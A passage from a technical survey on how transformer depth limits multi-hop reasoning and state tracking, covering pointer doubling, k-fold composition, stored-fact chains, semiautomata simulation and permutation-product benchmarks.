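Names in Depo2 are long, so a model must assemble each one from several tokens before matching it with another. Training uses newly generated rings of all sizes from three nodes up, with smaller rings somewhat more common, and draws k uniformly from one to the maximum. The tests use only the largest rings. These have at least 75 nodes, and the tests require at most 16 hops, so going backwards round the ring, the shortcut that worked on the ring of eight numbers, would take at least 59 steps and does not help.

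The largest plain transformer in the comparison has twelve layers, while doubling needs only four layers to follow four hops when every name is a single token. After training on Depo1 with up to eight hops, this model scored close to zero on four-hop questions. On Depo2 it failed altogether. Allen-Zhu inserted "Canon layers", which add to each token's vector a weighted mix of that vector and those of the three tokens before it. These layers increased the number of parameters by about 0.5%, and with them accuracy rose above 50% at eight hops on Depo1 and was high at sixteen hops on Depo2.

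A Canon layer can replace the attention layer that copies the previous token, but this saves at most one layer, which can't explain a reach two to four times as long. In some settings, models with Canon layers learned one-hop questions no faster than the plain ones but learned longer chains much faster. Putting Canon layers only in the first block recovered just a small part of the gain. Allen-Zhu therefore attributes the difference to how models learn deep tasks. They learn one hop, then two, then three, and at each stage the lower layers have to start preserving information that the shorter chains didn't require. Canon layers give the training signal a short route back to earlier tokens, where some of that information has to be. On this account, the scores measure how quickly an architecture learns, and Allen-Zhu expects the plain transformer to reach similar accuracy on Depo2 with unlimited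 training.

An experiment that holds the architecture fixed supports this reading. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers on ordinary text and then on Depo, with rings of ten nodes and up to four hops. These models still couldn't handle four-hop questions at the end of training. Other models with the same architecture first trained briefly to report what was left on a stack, where the last item in is the first out, after a sequence of "push" and "pop" operations. They reached nearly perfect accuracy at every number of hops. Four layers were therefore enough for four hops on these small rings, and the first group failed because of how it was trained.

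Even with Canon layers, recurrent and linear-attention models managed only about four hops, while transformers managed eight on Depo1 and sixteen on Depo2. Allen-Zhu found that the recurrent and linear-attention models struggled to reach 99% accuracy even on one or two hops, and that their errors accumulated. At 95% accuracy per hop, a chain of sixteen would come out right only 44% of the time. These models had plenty of memory, so their failures differ from those in the theorem about recurrent networks in k-hop induction, which result from a shortage of it. A ring of 75 nodes takes less than 1,700 bits to describe, and the recurrent state of one of the models, Mamba2, contains about 1.2 million numbers.

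Depo scores don't show whether the successful transformers walk the ring one hop at a time or use pointer doubling. Allen-Zhu mentions preliminary probing that found models processing the ring before the first question arrives, as doubling would require, but gives no details. Other researchers have assumed walking. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) uses Depo with up to four hops and describes the sequential computation it requires as inherently proportional to the number of hops, although pointer doubling would avoid that proportional growth.

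### Composing visible and hidden permutations

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove separate results about what a transformer can express and what it can learn in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. Their task, k-fold composition, alternates between lookups in the prompt and lookups in the weights. In their example, the prompt includes the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, a model has to recall from its weights that a quarterback plays football.

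In the formal version, the links are permutations of the numbers 1 to N. The prompt contains k permutations σ₁, …, σₖ, which change from one instance to the next. Another k permutations π₁, …, πₖ never appear in the prompt and stay the same throughout, so the model has to learn them. The answer for a starting number x is

f(σ, x) = σₖ(πₖ(… σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) …))

A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can compute this when k, the number of rounds, is a power of two. Each round applies a hidden permutation πᵢ and then a visible permutation σᵢ. The prompt lists every entry of every visible permutation, and position (i, j) holds the value σᵢ(j). In the first layer, position (i, j) attends to position (i, πᵢ(j)) and copies its value, σᵢ(πᵢ(j)). The attention weights encode the hidden permutations, so this layer computes the result of each round for every possible starting number at once. Each remaining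 layer doubles the number of consecutive rounds combined, so sixteen rounds, or 32 permutations, take five layers.

Storing links in the weights therefore doesn't always force a model to retrieve them one after another. Each hidden permutation has a fixed place in the chain, so the model can apply it before it knows the starting number, and the visible permutations provide a position for every number that might come up. However, the construction requires wide vectors, with kN(3 + log₂ k) entries, and it lets every position attend to every other, unlike in a language model.

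Learning the hidden permutations is much harder than expressing them. Wang and colleagues analyse this with the statistical-query model, in which each query gives the learner an average over all examples, accurate to within some tolerance, and the learner never sees individual examples. Gradient descent roughly fits this model because it updates the weights using averages over examples. A learner trained only on k-fold examples needs either N^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance as small as N^−Ω(k), where Ω(k) means at least some constant times k. As a rule of thumb, an average over n examples is accurate to about 1/√n, so either the computing time or the number of examples must grow exponentially with k.

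With unlimited computing time, a learner could solve the task from on the order of kN log N examples, which is a hundred or two for sixteen rounds on five numbers. But one badly wrong permutation scrambles the answer. While most of the learner's guesses are wrong, improving one of them barely raises its score, so the averages don't indicate how to adjust the guesses.

Training on easier examples first removes this obstacle. In the curriculum that Wang and colleagues analyse, the model trains on one round, then on two, four, eight and so on up to k, and each stage trains one layer. Once the first layer computes single rounds correctly, the two-round task needs only one more lookup, and the correct lookup stands out in the average. The number of examples needed then grows only polynomially, on the order of k⁴N⁶ for each stage, ignoring logarithmic factors. For sixteen rounds on five numbers,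 this is still about a billion examples per stage.

They also prove that presenting the same easy and hard examples together works just as well. In their set-up, an untrained layer spreads its attention evenly, so its output carries no information about the answer and the layers above can't learn from it. The first layer therefore learns first, which makes its output informative enough for the second layer to learn from, and the layers train in the right order without a schedule for the examples.

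These guarantees cover a simplified transformer that has no MLPs and in which the matrices that determine what attention copies are fixed in advance to suit the construction. Wang and colleagues also dropped these simplifications and trained a standard transformer on 100,000 examples. It learned four-round composition from an even mix of one-, two- and four-round examples, but not from four-round examples alone.

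The k-hop experiments of Sanford and colleagues also mixed easy and hard questions, as does Depo. The lower bound does not apply directly to either, because the correct function is the same for every instance and has no hidden part that a learner must discover. Even so, the results on k-fold composition suggest why a model might fail at long chains if it never sees short ones.

### Chains of stored facts

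Yao and colleagues tested chains whose links are all stored in the model's weights. They invented 500 people, divided them into five levels of 100, and gave each person 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "advisor", to randomly chosen people one level up. A smaller version has 250 people and 10 relations. The training text contains every fact ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert") and a sample of answered questions ("Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?"). The test questions are new combinations of the same facts. The model, a twelve-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained from scratch, must name the right person without writing out intermediate steps.

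With enough training questions, the model learned to follow two, three and four hops almost perfectly. The table gives the smallest number of training questions, among the amounts tested, that brought accuracy above 80%, and the number of possible questions.

| Hops | 500 people, 20 relations | Share of all questions | 250 people, 10 relations | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 4,000 | 80% |
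| 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 20,000 | 40% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 80,000 | 16% |

In the larger version, each extra hop requires ten times as many training questions. When trained on one million four-hop questions instead of two million, the model got only 6.3% right. Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, which fits the data, although there are only three points. The required share of all possible questions falls with each hop, so the successful models had not just memorised most of them. On the smaller version, larger models with up to 770 million parameters needed just as many training questions.

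To find the cause, Yao and colleagues limited the number of relations that could appear in the first two places of a four-hop question. With just one relation in each place, the model learned the task from only 20,000 questions. They conclude that the number of combinations of relations matters more than the number of facts in the chain. However, fixing the first two relations also shortens the task, because the model can learn where they lead as a single table and then needs only three lookups for a nominal four-hop question.

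The trained model follows the chain one person at a time. Probes could find all the intermediate people only at the last position before the answer. Yao and colleagues then replaced the vector at that position with one from a question in which a single intermediate person was different. The replacement had the most effect in the first layer when the first person differed, in layers two and three when the second differed, and in deeper layers for later people.

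The questions list the relations before the name, so the model could have begun combining the relations before it reached the name, but apparently it did not. When Yao and colleagues replaced only MLP outputs, replacements at the relations' positions affected the answer only in the first layer. This is hard to reconcile with the model combining the relations, which would take several rounds of computation.

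### How many layers these chains need

Yao and colleagues also trained shallower models on the smaller version, using the amounts of data that had been enough for twelve layers:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

If 90% counts as success, two hops need three layers, three hops need four and four hops need five. With chains this short, it is hard to tell whether the growth is linear, as it appears, or logarithmic. Doubling takes the same number of rounds for three hops as for four, so the only real evidence against it in the table is the gap at four layers between 100% on three hops and 83% on four. More training data might have closed that gap.

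The two-layer model's 25% on four hops is also odd, since random guessing among 50 people gives 2%. This may be partly because the generated facts can give several people the same instructor, so chains that start from different people tend to merge. In a random world of this size, a given sequence of four relations leads, across all starting people, to only about 16 of the 50 people at the top level. Depo and k-fold composition avoid this because they use permutations, which never merge two chains.

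Yao and colleagues back up their experiments with a theorem. For some sets of relations, a transformer with L layers, H heads per layer, vectors of length d and numbers stored with p bits must satisfy

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The proof is a communication argument with two parties, one that knows the relations and one that knows the name. The second party can learn about the relations only through the attention heads at the last few positions. If those heads carry too few bits, the second party can't distinguish all the functions that k relations can form. The theorem assumes that where the heads attend doesn't depend on the name in the question.

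This bound is far too weak to explain the table. For GPT-2 small at 16-bit precision, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula requires a second layer only for chains of more than 1.2 million hops. The bound establishes a trade-off between depth and width. Depth has to grow in proportion to k only if width, precision and the number of heads stay fixed while k increases without limit. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some sets of relations allow much shallower solutions.

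### What a curriculum changes

Training on shorter questions also helps when the facts are stored in the weights, but the order matters more than it does in the theory of k-fold composition. Yao and colleagues trained a model on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions, then four-hop ones. In the larger version, this reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from two million to 100,000. Including the 132,000 shorter questions, the total was about a ninth of the original. The test set excluded any question that contained one of the shorter training questions, so the model couldn't succeed by recalling part of the answer. The curriculum slowed the growth in data but didn't stop it, as three-hop and four-hop questions still needed two and five times as many examples as two-hop questions.

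Yao and colleagues tracked the model through training and found that the lookups for the first hops formed in shallow layers during the first stage, and that later stages built on them. The proof by Wang and colleagues describes similar layer-by-layer learning, but there each stage doubles the number of hops the model can follow instead of adding one.

Mixing all the questions together from the start helped only modestly, and four hops still needed two million questions. In the theory of k-fold composition, however, a mixture worked as well as a curriculum. Memorisation may explain the difference. Yao and colleagues trained on each question many times, so a model could start memorising the hard questions before it had properly learned the easy ones. The simplified model in the proof can't do this, because its upper layers can't learn anything until the lower ones work. Nobody has tested this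 explanation, and the two studies also differ in architecture and in how they weight the easy examples.

### Storage against hops

Apart from data, a transformer needs space to store the facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a transformer has to store to follow chains among N people with R relations, where each relation is a permutation of the people. For one hop, the vector that represents a person can contain the answers to all R questions about them side by side, and a small MLP picks out the right one. This requires vectors of length proportional to R log N.

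They give two ways to extend this to k hops in a single forward pass, both with k layers:

| Method | Length of each person's vector | Width of the MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Look up each fact in the weights | k + log N + log R | N·R |
| Store every possible chain in the person's vector | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
| Write out each step (one layer) | R log N + k | R log N |

These growth rates omit constant factors. For 2,048 people, 16 relations and four hops, the first method needs MLPs about 33,000 units wide in every layer, because each layer has its own copy of the facts. The second needs vectors with about 720,000 entries. In the last row, the model writes each intermediate person's name as text and reads it back in. This gives it access to that person's own vector, so every hop becomes a one-hop question.

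Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that some such storage requirement is unavoidable without written steps. If a person's vector has fewer than about R bits, the rest of the network must store at least on the order of N log N bits. The requirement disappears only when the vector has more than about Rᵏ bits. Between these two sizes, they prove a minimum of only around N/Rᵏ bits, which they suspect is too low. The theorem doesn't bound the number of layers, so the k layers in both methods may not be necessary.

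In experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues, a one-layer transformer with vectors of length 256 became much less accurate as hops and relations increased, but was nearly perfect on four hops and 16 relations when it wrote out the steps. They attribute the failures to lack of space. Lack of data could have contributed too, since training covered at most 15 million of the 134 million possible four-hop questions with 16 relations. Lack of depth is another possible cause, since a single layer can't chain lookups.

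### Logarithmic or linear depth

The theorems don't contradict each other. A chain of relations is a system whose state is the current person and whose inputs are the relations. Liu, Ash and colleagues showed that a transformer can simulate any such system with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs, as long as the transformer's width can grow with the number of states. This applies whether the links are stored in the prompt or in the weights. Yao and colleagues' linear bound applies only when the network is too narrow to carry the combined relations, and GPT-2 small is far from that limit with chains of four.

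The trained models differ more than the theorems do. Some of the transformers trained on k-hop induction had attention patterns close to doubling, while the one trained on stored facts followed the chain one hop at a time. But the k-hop models had to follow as many as 16 hops with six layers. The stored-facts model had twelve layers for four hops, so doubling was hardly necessary. Going one hop at a time also let it reuse the individual facts it had already learned, whereas doubling would have required it to compose whole tables that aren't laid out at any position in the question.

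A fair comparison would give a model more hops over stored facts than it has layers, but the amount of data required has so far discouraged this. With 20 relations there are 320 million possible five-hop questions, and if the tenfold growth continued, a model would need 20 million of them without a curriculum. Using fewer relations would make longer chains practical. With two relations and 100 starting people, there are only 25,600 possible eight-hop questions. A four-layer model that learned to answer them from a modest share could not be following one hop per layer.

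## Simulating finite automata

A chain of relations is an example of a finite automaton, a machine whose state changes with each input. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved how many layers a transformer needs to simulate such machines and then trained models on nineteen of them.

### States and inputs

A semiautomaton has a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for every pair of state and input. From a starting state q₀, the inputs σ₁, …, σ_T produce the states

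q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t) for t = 1, …, T

The task is to report the state after every input. Each state depends on the one before, so the nominal step count is T.

In the smallest interesting example, the parity switch, each 1 flips the switch and each 0 leaves it unchanged. In another, a walker moves left on input L and right on input R along a line of cells with a wall at each end, and a move into a wall has no effect. On a line of four cells numbered 0 to 3, starting at 0, the inputs R R L R R R L L take the walker through cells 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The sixth input does nothing because the walker is already at the right-hand wall.

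### Composing functions

A network can regroup the steps by treating each input as a function on the whole set of states, written as a list of where each state goes. On the four-cell line, R is [1, 2, 3, 3] and L is [0, 0, 1, 2]. R followed by L is [0, 1, 2, 2], and L followed by R is [1, 1, 2, 3]. The two moves don't always cancel because of the walls. Each combination is also a list of four numbers, and the network can compute it without knowing where the walker was.

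Liu and colleagues prove that ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers are enough to simulate any semiautomaton on inputs of length T. Their construction is an associative scan. Each position starts with the function that its own input applies to the state. In the first layer, it composes that function with the one held one position back, and this distance doubles with each later layer. One attention head reads the position's own function, another reads the earlier one, and the MLP composes them. Extra positions before the start of the sequence hold the function that sends every state to q₀. Once a position's composed function reaches back that far, it gives the same output for every state, and that output is the automaton's state at that position.

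For 100 inputs this takes seven layers. The vectors need only 2|Q| + 2 entries, which is ten for the four-cell line.

### Automata that need only a fixed number of layers

For many semiautomata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the length of the input. The proof uses a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which states that every finite semiautomaton can be built from simple parts in a fixed order, where each part receives the input and the states of the parts before it. A semiautomaton is solvable if it can be built from only memory units, which hold the last value written to them, and counters that wrap round at a prime number.

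A transformer can simulate a memory unit or a counter in one layer. For a memory unit, an attention head looks up the most recent write. For a counter, a head spreads its attention evenly over the inputs to add them up, and the MLP computes the remainder.

Suppose a walker on a ring of three cells has a direction as well as a position, and the inputs are "advance" and "reverse". The order of the inputs matters because, starting at cell 0 and facing clockwise, "advance, reverse" leaves the walker at cell 1, while "reverse, advance" leaves it at cell 2. But the direction depends only on the number of reversals. One layer can count the reversals before each input to determine the walker's direction, which turns each "advance" into +1 or −1. The next layer adds these values and takes the remainder after dividing by three. The functions in this example form the group S3, so two layers are enough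 for S3 at any length, provided the MLPs can handle the totals involved.

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any solvable semiautomaton with on the order of |Q|² log |Q| layers, whatever the length of the input. This bound is of little practical use. With the constants from the proof, it comes to roughly a hundred layers for four states, with MLPs billions of units wide, while the scan would need only seven narrow layers for a sequence of 100 inputs. The theorem is more useful as a guide to which automata might have simple solutions like the one for S3.

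The walker on a line has an even shorter solution, with two attention layers for any number of inputs and any number of cells. It works in four steps:

1. The first layer adds up the moves as if there were no walls. In the eight-move example, the running totals are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2.
2. The second layer looks back from the current position until it has seen as many different totals as there are cells. Here it has to go back to the third move, which covers the totals 1, 2, 3 and 4.
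3. Within that stretch, the network finds the latest position of the highest total (the sixth move) and of the lowest (the third). Whichever came later marks a moment when the walker was at a wall. It was the highest total, so the walker was at the right-hand wall, cell 3.
4. The total has fallen by two since then, so the walker is now at cell 1.

The second layer needs a separate head for each possible difference between the current total and an earlier one, so the number of heads grows with the number of cells. Comparing the heads' results also requires a deep or very wide MLP, or a max-pooling operation that standard transformers don't have. Simulating the line therefore takes few rounds of communication between positions, but some of the computation moves into the MLP.

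### Parity against S5

Parity needs only one counter, and hence one layer. Evenly spread attention computes the proportion of 1s, so the same count gives different values at different positions. Liu and colleagues solve this by adding a position at the start that absorbs just enough attention to make the output depend only on the count. The MLP then needs an entry for every count that can occur. For parity at length 100, their construction uses 800 hidden units, and the number doubles when the length doubles. A periodic activation function such as a sine would avoid this growth, but ordinary transformers don't use one.

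In the S5 task, each input is a reordering of five objects. S5 is not solvable, and Liu and colleagues show that, unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and limited precision can simulate a non-solvable semiautomaton at every length.

This follows from a 1986 theorem by David Barrington that converts logical circuits into products of permutations. The construction uses two permutations *a* and *b* for which *a b a*⁻¹ *b*⁻¹ moves at least one object. To compute "x and y", it includes *a* and *a*⁻¹ only if x is true, and *b* and *b*⁻¹ only if y is true. The product is *a b a*⁻¹ *b*⁻¹ if both are true; otherwise, the remaining permutations cancel and leave every object in place. These products can serve as the *a* and *b* of a larger formula, so each level of the circuit makes the sequence about four times as long. A circuit of logarithmic depth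 therefore becomes a sequence of polynomial length, and a transformer that could multiply such sequences in a fixed number of layers could solve every problem in NC1.

The trick of nesting products of the form *a b a*⁻¹ *b*⁻¹ works at every level in S5. In S3 it fails at the second level, because every first-level product is a rotation of the three objects. Rotations give the same result in any order, so the second-level product always cancels. Parity flips also give the same result in any order, so they cancel at the first level.

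Whether a machine is solvable depends on how its functions combine, and a non-solvable machine can have very few states. Tracking one object through a series of even reorderings of five objects takes only five states and involves every function in A5, the group of those reorderings. Liu and colleagues say that the smallest non-solvable example has 60 states, but 60 is the number of reorderings in A5.

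### Nineteen automata, one to sixteen layers

To test whether training finds such solutions, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2-style transformers on nineteen semiautomata, including counters, bounded lines, nested brackets and several permutation groups. Each sequence had 100 random inputs, and the training data gave the correct state at every position. They measured accuracy as the share of positions where the model predicted the correct state, so the easy early positions counted as much as the late ones.

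The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% on all nineteen. The table shows seven of these nineteen. Its last two columns give the smallest number of layers at which the best run exceeded 99%, and the median run's score with that many layers.

| Task | States | Solvable? | Layers needed | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | Yes | 2 | 83% |
| Line of nine cells | 9 | Yes | 2 | 100% |
| S3 | 6 | Yes | 5 | 81% |
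| A4 (even orderings of four objects) | 12 | Yes | 10 | 74% |
| S4 (all orderings of four objects) | 24 | Yes | 13 | 91% |
| A5 | 60 | No | 7 | 77% |
| S5 | 120 | No | 13 | 91% |

These depths are all far below one layer per input, so the models clearly worked in parallel. But the table doesn't show the theoretical divide between solvable and non-solvable tasks. S4 needed as many layers as S5, and A5 needed fewer than A4, even though every calculation in A4 is also a calculation in A5. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger groups may be easier to learn in one respect, because each label carries more information. The theoretical divide is also about how depth grows with length, which an experiment at a single length can't measure. Merrill and Sabharwal later varied the length and found that the depth needed for A5 grew roughly with the logarithm of the length.

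Training was also unreliable. Accuracy sometimes fell after rising, and results varied widely with the random starting point. In theory parity needs only one layer, but the median run with twelve layers scored 86%. The experiment is good evidence that training can find shortcuts but much weaker evidence that it usually does.

Liu and colleagues examined the models' internals only briefly. In a four-layer model trained on the nine-cell line, some heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly, as adding up the moves would require. Some heads in the last layer attended to the most recent visits to a wall and to nothing earlier. This pattern resembles the two-layer construction, but they did not intervene on the heads to test whether the model's answers depended on them.

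### Unusual counts, longer inputs and sparse labels

The same study compared transformers with an LSTM, a standard recurrent network. Both did well on ordinary test sequences, but their results diverged when the test data differed from the training data or when the training data left out some of the states.

The transformers trained on parity with sequences of 40 symbols lost accuracy when the share of 1s moved away from half, while the LSTM stayed perfect at every share from 5% to 95%. The transformers did worse with too few 1s than with too many, even though every long training sequence passes through low counts before reaching high ones. They had probably learned counts together with positions. A count of two is common near the start of a training sequence, but fewer than one in a billion sequences of 40 symbols have two or fewer 1s by the end. Randomly shifting the position numbers during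 training, which weakens the link between count and position, made the transformers much better at low counts.

Transformers trained on 40-symbol sequences were also much less accurate on longer ones, up to 128 symbols, for both parity and nested brackets. Random position shifts again improved accuracy, as did removing position information, but the transformer still did not match the LSTM's perfect score with either change.

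Parity remains a problem in more recent tests. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) compares tasks that depend on how many times a symbol occurs. On a majority task, transformers stayed above 96% on strings longer than any in training. They failed on a version of parity in which a string counts as correct only if the number of *a*s is even and no greater than a fixed limit. The limit means the model has to tell odd from even only among a few small counts, but it still could not do so reliably in longer strings.

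When the training data included labels for only a random fraction of the states in sequences of 100 permutations, the transformer's accuracy on S5 fell as the labels became rarer, but the LSTM's did not. Leaving out labels did not affect parity. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports a similar result in a more natural setting, where the permutations are variable assignments in a Python session and occasional print statements show part of the state. DeltaNet, a recent type of recurrent network, learned the task from this limited information, but transformers failed to generalise.

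### Why a correct shortcut can generalise badly

A counting solution to parity can be right on every sequence of 40 symbols and wrong on most sequences of 80. It depends on the count, which the automaton doesn't track. The rule for updating the state has only four cases (two states and two inputs), and a training set covers all of them thousands of times. A recurrent network that has learned those four cases can apply them to sequences of any length. The counting solution has to map each possible count to an answer. There are 41 possible counts at length 40 and 129 at length 128, and learning the answers for counts up to 40 doesn't determine the answer for 41.

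The number of layers limits how long a sequence a scan can handle. Each layer doubles the number of inputs covered, so a seven-layer scan covers at most 128. A longer sequence needs more layers, which a trained network can't add.

Liu and colleagues found that transformers can learn the step-by-step method if they write down each state and read it back. They interleaved the inputs with the states, so that the model could predict the next state from only the last written state and the newest input. This alone did not improve accuracy on longer sequences, because the model could ignore the written states and use the same shortcut as before. The researchers also had to bias attention towards recent positions. With both changes, the transformer matched the LSTM's perfect accuracy on unusual proportions of 1s and on longer sequences. However, it needs a separate forward pass for every input, so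 it loses the shortcut's speed.

Shortcuts tied to particular lengths also take more data to learn. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured this in more than 200,000 training runs. They looked for the smallest training set from which a model could learn each length on its own, and the smallest from which it could learn all lengths together, and defined a sharing factor:

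κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

Here N₂ is the number of examples needed for length 2 alone, and so on up to the maximum length L, while N_joint is the number needed for all lengths at once. κ is well above 1 if what a model learns at one length helps with the others, and about 1 if the model learns a separate method for each length.

On addition modulo 5, recurrent networks had a κ far above 1 when trained on either final answers or the running total after each input, while six-layer transformers had a κ near or below 1. When sequences ranged from 2 to 20 numbers and every running total was labeled, a transformer needed about two million examples to learn the task and an LSTM needed 80. The same transformer needed only about 9,000 examples when every sequence had exactly 20 numbers.

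When the transformer wrote out the running totals after the whole input, it needed only 1,700 examples to learn mixed lengths, down from two million. However, its sharing factor was then only 0.28 on sequences of up to ten numbers, so learning all the lengths together took more than three times as much data as learning them separately. These models also failed on longer sequences. Throughout their experiments, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that models with a high sharing factor generalised to new lengths and those with a low one did not. This agrees with the earlier finding that written steps alone don't make a transformer learn a rule that works at any length.

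### Four levels of state tracking

Parity and S5 are artificial extremes, and most tracking in ordinary text or code is simpler than either. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a benchmark with four levels of difficulty. Each level corresponds to a kind of variable assignment in a program and to the parts that the Krohn–Rhodes theorem requires.

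| Level | Assignments | Parts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | A variable keeps its first value: `let x = 4` | Flags that stay set once they are set | Has any 1 appeared yet? |
| Aperiodic | New values replace old ones: `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Memory units | The bounded line |
| Soluble (another word for solvable) | A variable changes by a set amount: `x = x + 5`, wrapping round at a maximum | Memory units and counters | Parity, S3 |
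| General finite | Variables exchange values: `x, y = y, x` | Any | S5 |

An automaton is aperiodic if repeating any input eventually stops changing its state. For example, a walker that keeps moving left reaches the wall and stays there. A parity switch is not aperiodic, because it flips every time it receives a 1.

StateBench first generates a general finite problem, then derives three other versions from it. It replaces each exchange of values with an increment that gives the same result, or with a direct assignment of that result. In the r-trivial version, every assignment repeats the variable's initial value. All four versions therefore have the same number of variables and the same number of assignments, from 8 to 64,000.

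Theoretical results place each type of network at a level, but a transformer's level depends heavily on the precision assumed. Transformers with a fixed number of bits can handle roughly the r-trivial level. With more precision inside attention, they can handle only part of the aperiodic level. The second result relies on *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), which describes algebraically what C-RASP, the counting model of transformers, can express. An idealised transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of the length can handle exactly the soluble level, if TC0 and NC1 are different. Its counters take eight layers each and work at every length, so they don't need the ever-larger tables in Liu and colleagues' construction.

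The main alternative in these tests is Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network whose state is a matrix S:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

If α is 1, each update removes a fraction β of what the matrix stores under the key *k* and writes the value *v* there. When β is 1, the new value completely replaces the old one, as an aperiodic assignment requires. Some versions of the network allow β up to 2, and at β = 2 the update reverses the sign of the stored value, which makes parity easy. A single update can also swap two variables, because a swap reverses the difference between them and leaves their sum unchanged. With β up to 2, Gated DeltaNet can in theory handle all four levels.

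The researchers trained models of 275 million parameters on 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000:

| Level | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial and aperiodic | Learns the training lengths, fails on much longer ones | Perfect up to 64,000 | Perfect up to 64,000 |
| Soluble | Fails beyond the training lengths | Perfect up to 64,000 | Perfect up to 64,000 |
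| General finite | Does not fully learn even the training lengths | Learns the training lengths, fails beyond them | Works up to about ten times the training length |

Hybrid networks that combine attention with Gated DeltaNet did about as well as Gated DeltaNet alone.

Even the weakest theoretical transformer can handle r-trivial problems at any length, but the trained transformers could not. Those without position information failed as soon as the sequences were longer than in training, and those with rotary position encoding, a common method, worked only up to about ten times the training length. A test that stopped at four times the training length would have missed the second failure.

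Gated DeltaNet with β up to 1 did better than expected. Grazzi and colleagues had proved in 2025 that such a network can't compute parity, because it can shrink a stored value but never reverse it. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives an example in which rounding makes parity possible. The update multiplies a pair of numbers by the matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and the network rounds every product to two decimal places. Starting from (0.12, 0.15), the first update gives (0.11, 0.16) and the second gives (0.12, 0.15) again, so the pair alternates between two values, as tracking parity requires. In exact arithmetic, the second update would change nothing. The example proves that such a network can compute parity this way, but nobody has shown that trained ones do.

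At the general finite level, no network reached the full length. Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 can in theory solve every length, so its failure at long lengths comes from training. Problems were harder for all the networks when changing a variable at any of many steps could affect the final answer. This property, called sensitivity, is low in r-trivial and aperiodic problems and high in the other two levels. In a set of short, real Python programs, sensitivity was very low for many programs and very high for many others.

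Language models trained on general text show a similar split. Two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, one of them a hybrid, did well on r-trivial problems, reached about 90% on aperiodic ones and were no better than chance on general finite ones. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna all did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems, but their accuracy on soluble and general finite problems fell to chance as the inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

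## How depth limits the length of permutation products

In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments on A5, transformers needed about five extra layers each time a product of permutations doubled in length. Depth also helped in other experiments, but the transformers needed closer to one extra layer per doubling.

### A product worked by hand

A permutation of five objects can be written as a list of where each object goes. The permutation *p* = [2, 3, 1, 4, 5] moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3 and the one in place 3 to place 1, and leaves the other two alone. Two more examples are *q* = [1, 2, 4, 5, 3] and *r* = [2, 1, 4, 3, 5]. Each can be made with two swaps, so all three are even and belong to A5. The table tracks each object through *p*, then *q*, then *r*.

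| Object that starts in place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place after *p* | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Place after *p* and *q* | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Place after *p*, *q* and *r* | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The product is [1, 3, 2, 5, 4]. The order matters, because *p* followed by *q* gives [2, 4, 1, 5, 3], while *q* followed by *p* gives [2, 3, 4, 5, 1]. The grouping doesn't matter, so a network could first combine *q* and *r* into [2, 1, 3, 5, 4] and apply this after *p* to get the same final product.

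The model receives each of the 60 elements of A5 as a single token rather than as a list, so it has to learn a multiplication table with 3,600 entries from examples. For S5, which has 120 elements, the table has 14,400 entries. At each position, the correct output is the product of all the elements so far.

The answer is also hard to guess. Every permutation can be undone, so changing any one element of the sequence changes the final product. If a model misses one random element out of a hundred, all 60 possible products remain equally likely, and it is right one time in 60.

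### Why A5 and S5 became the standard test

Barrington's theorem shows that the S5 word problem is as hard as any problem in NC1. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) connected this word problem to more familiar tasks in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. They describe a chess position in which each permutation of five objects corresponds to a fixed sequence of legal moves. A model that could always report the board after a list of moves, each given only as a starting square and a target square, could therefore multiply permutations. The construction ignores only the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw. They suggest that permutation products can be converted in similar ways into problems of running Python code and tracking who has what in a conversation.

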